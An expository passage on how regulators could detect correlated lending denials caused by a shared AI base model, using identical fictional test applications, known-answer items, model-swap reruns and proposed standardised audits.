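Toups and colleagues note that often no single decision-maker can see the others' decisions, and none is responsible for the combined result. One solution is to link real decisions about the same applicant at several lenders. Public mortgage records can't easily be linked this way because they don't identify applicants. Credit bureaus could help, because they usually record both a lender's credit check and any loan that follows. But a credit check with no loan after it might mean that the applicant turned down an offer. People also tend to stop applying once a lender approves them, so an unusually large share of those with five applications would already have been refused by other lenders.

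A regulator could avoid these problems by giving every lender the same 2,000 fictional applications and comparing the decisions, without collecting anyone's personal data. If five lenders each denied 20% of the applications independently, the expected number denied by all five would be about one. That number would be about 41 in the example where a shared model determines 10% of cases. But it would also be about 31 in the example where some applicants are riskier, so the count alone would not identify the cause.

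The regulator could include applications with known answers, such as payslips with verified incomes, and check whether the lenders misread the same ones. It could then ask some lenders to rerun the test, changing only the base model. If fewer applications failed at every lender, the shared model probably contributed to the earlier failures. The sample should also include lenders that don't use that base model, so that the regulator doesn't mistake the model's errors for weak applications.

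Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standardised audits that measure how closely firms' biases match. In their hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, and that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. A software vendor that serves many lenders could run the same test set through each lender's version of its tool, but it would miss lenders that use the same base model through another vendor.
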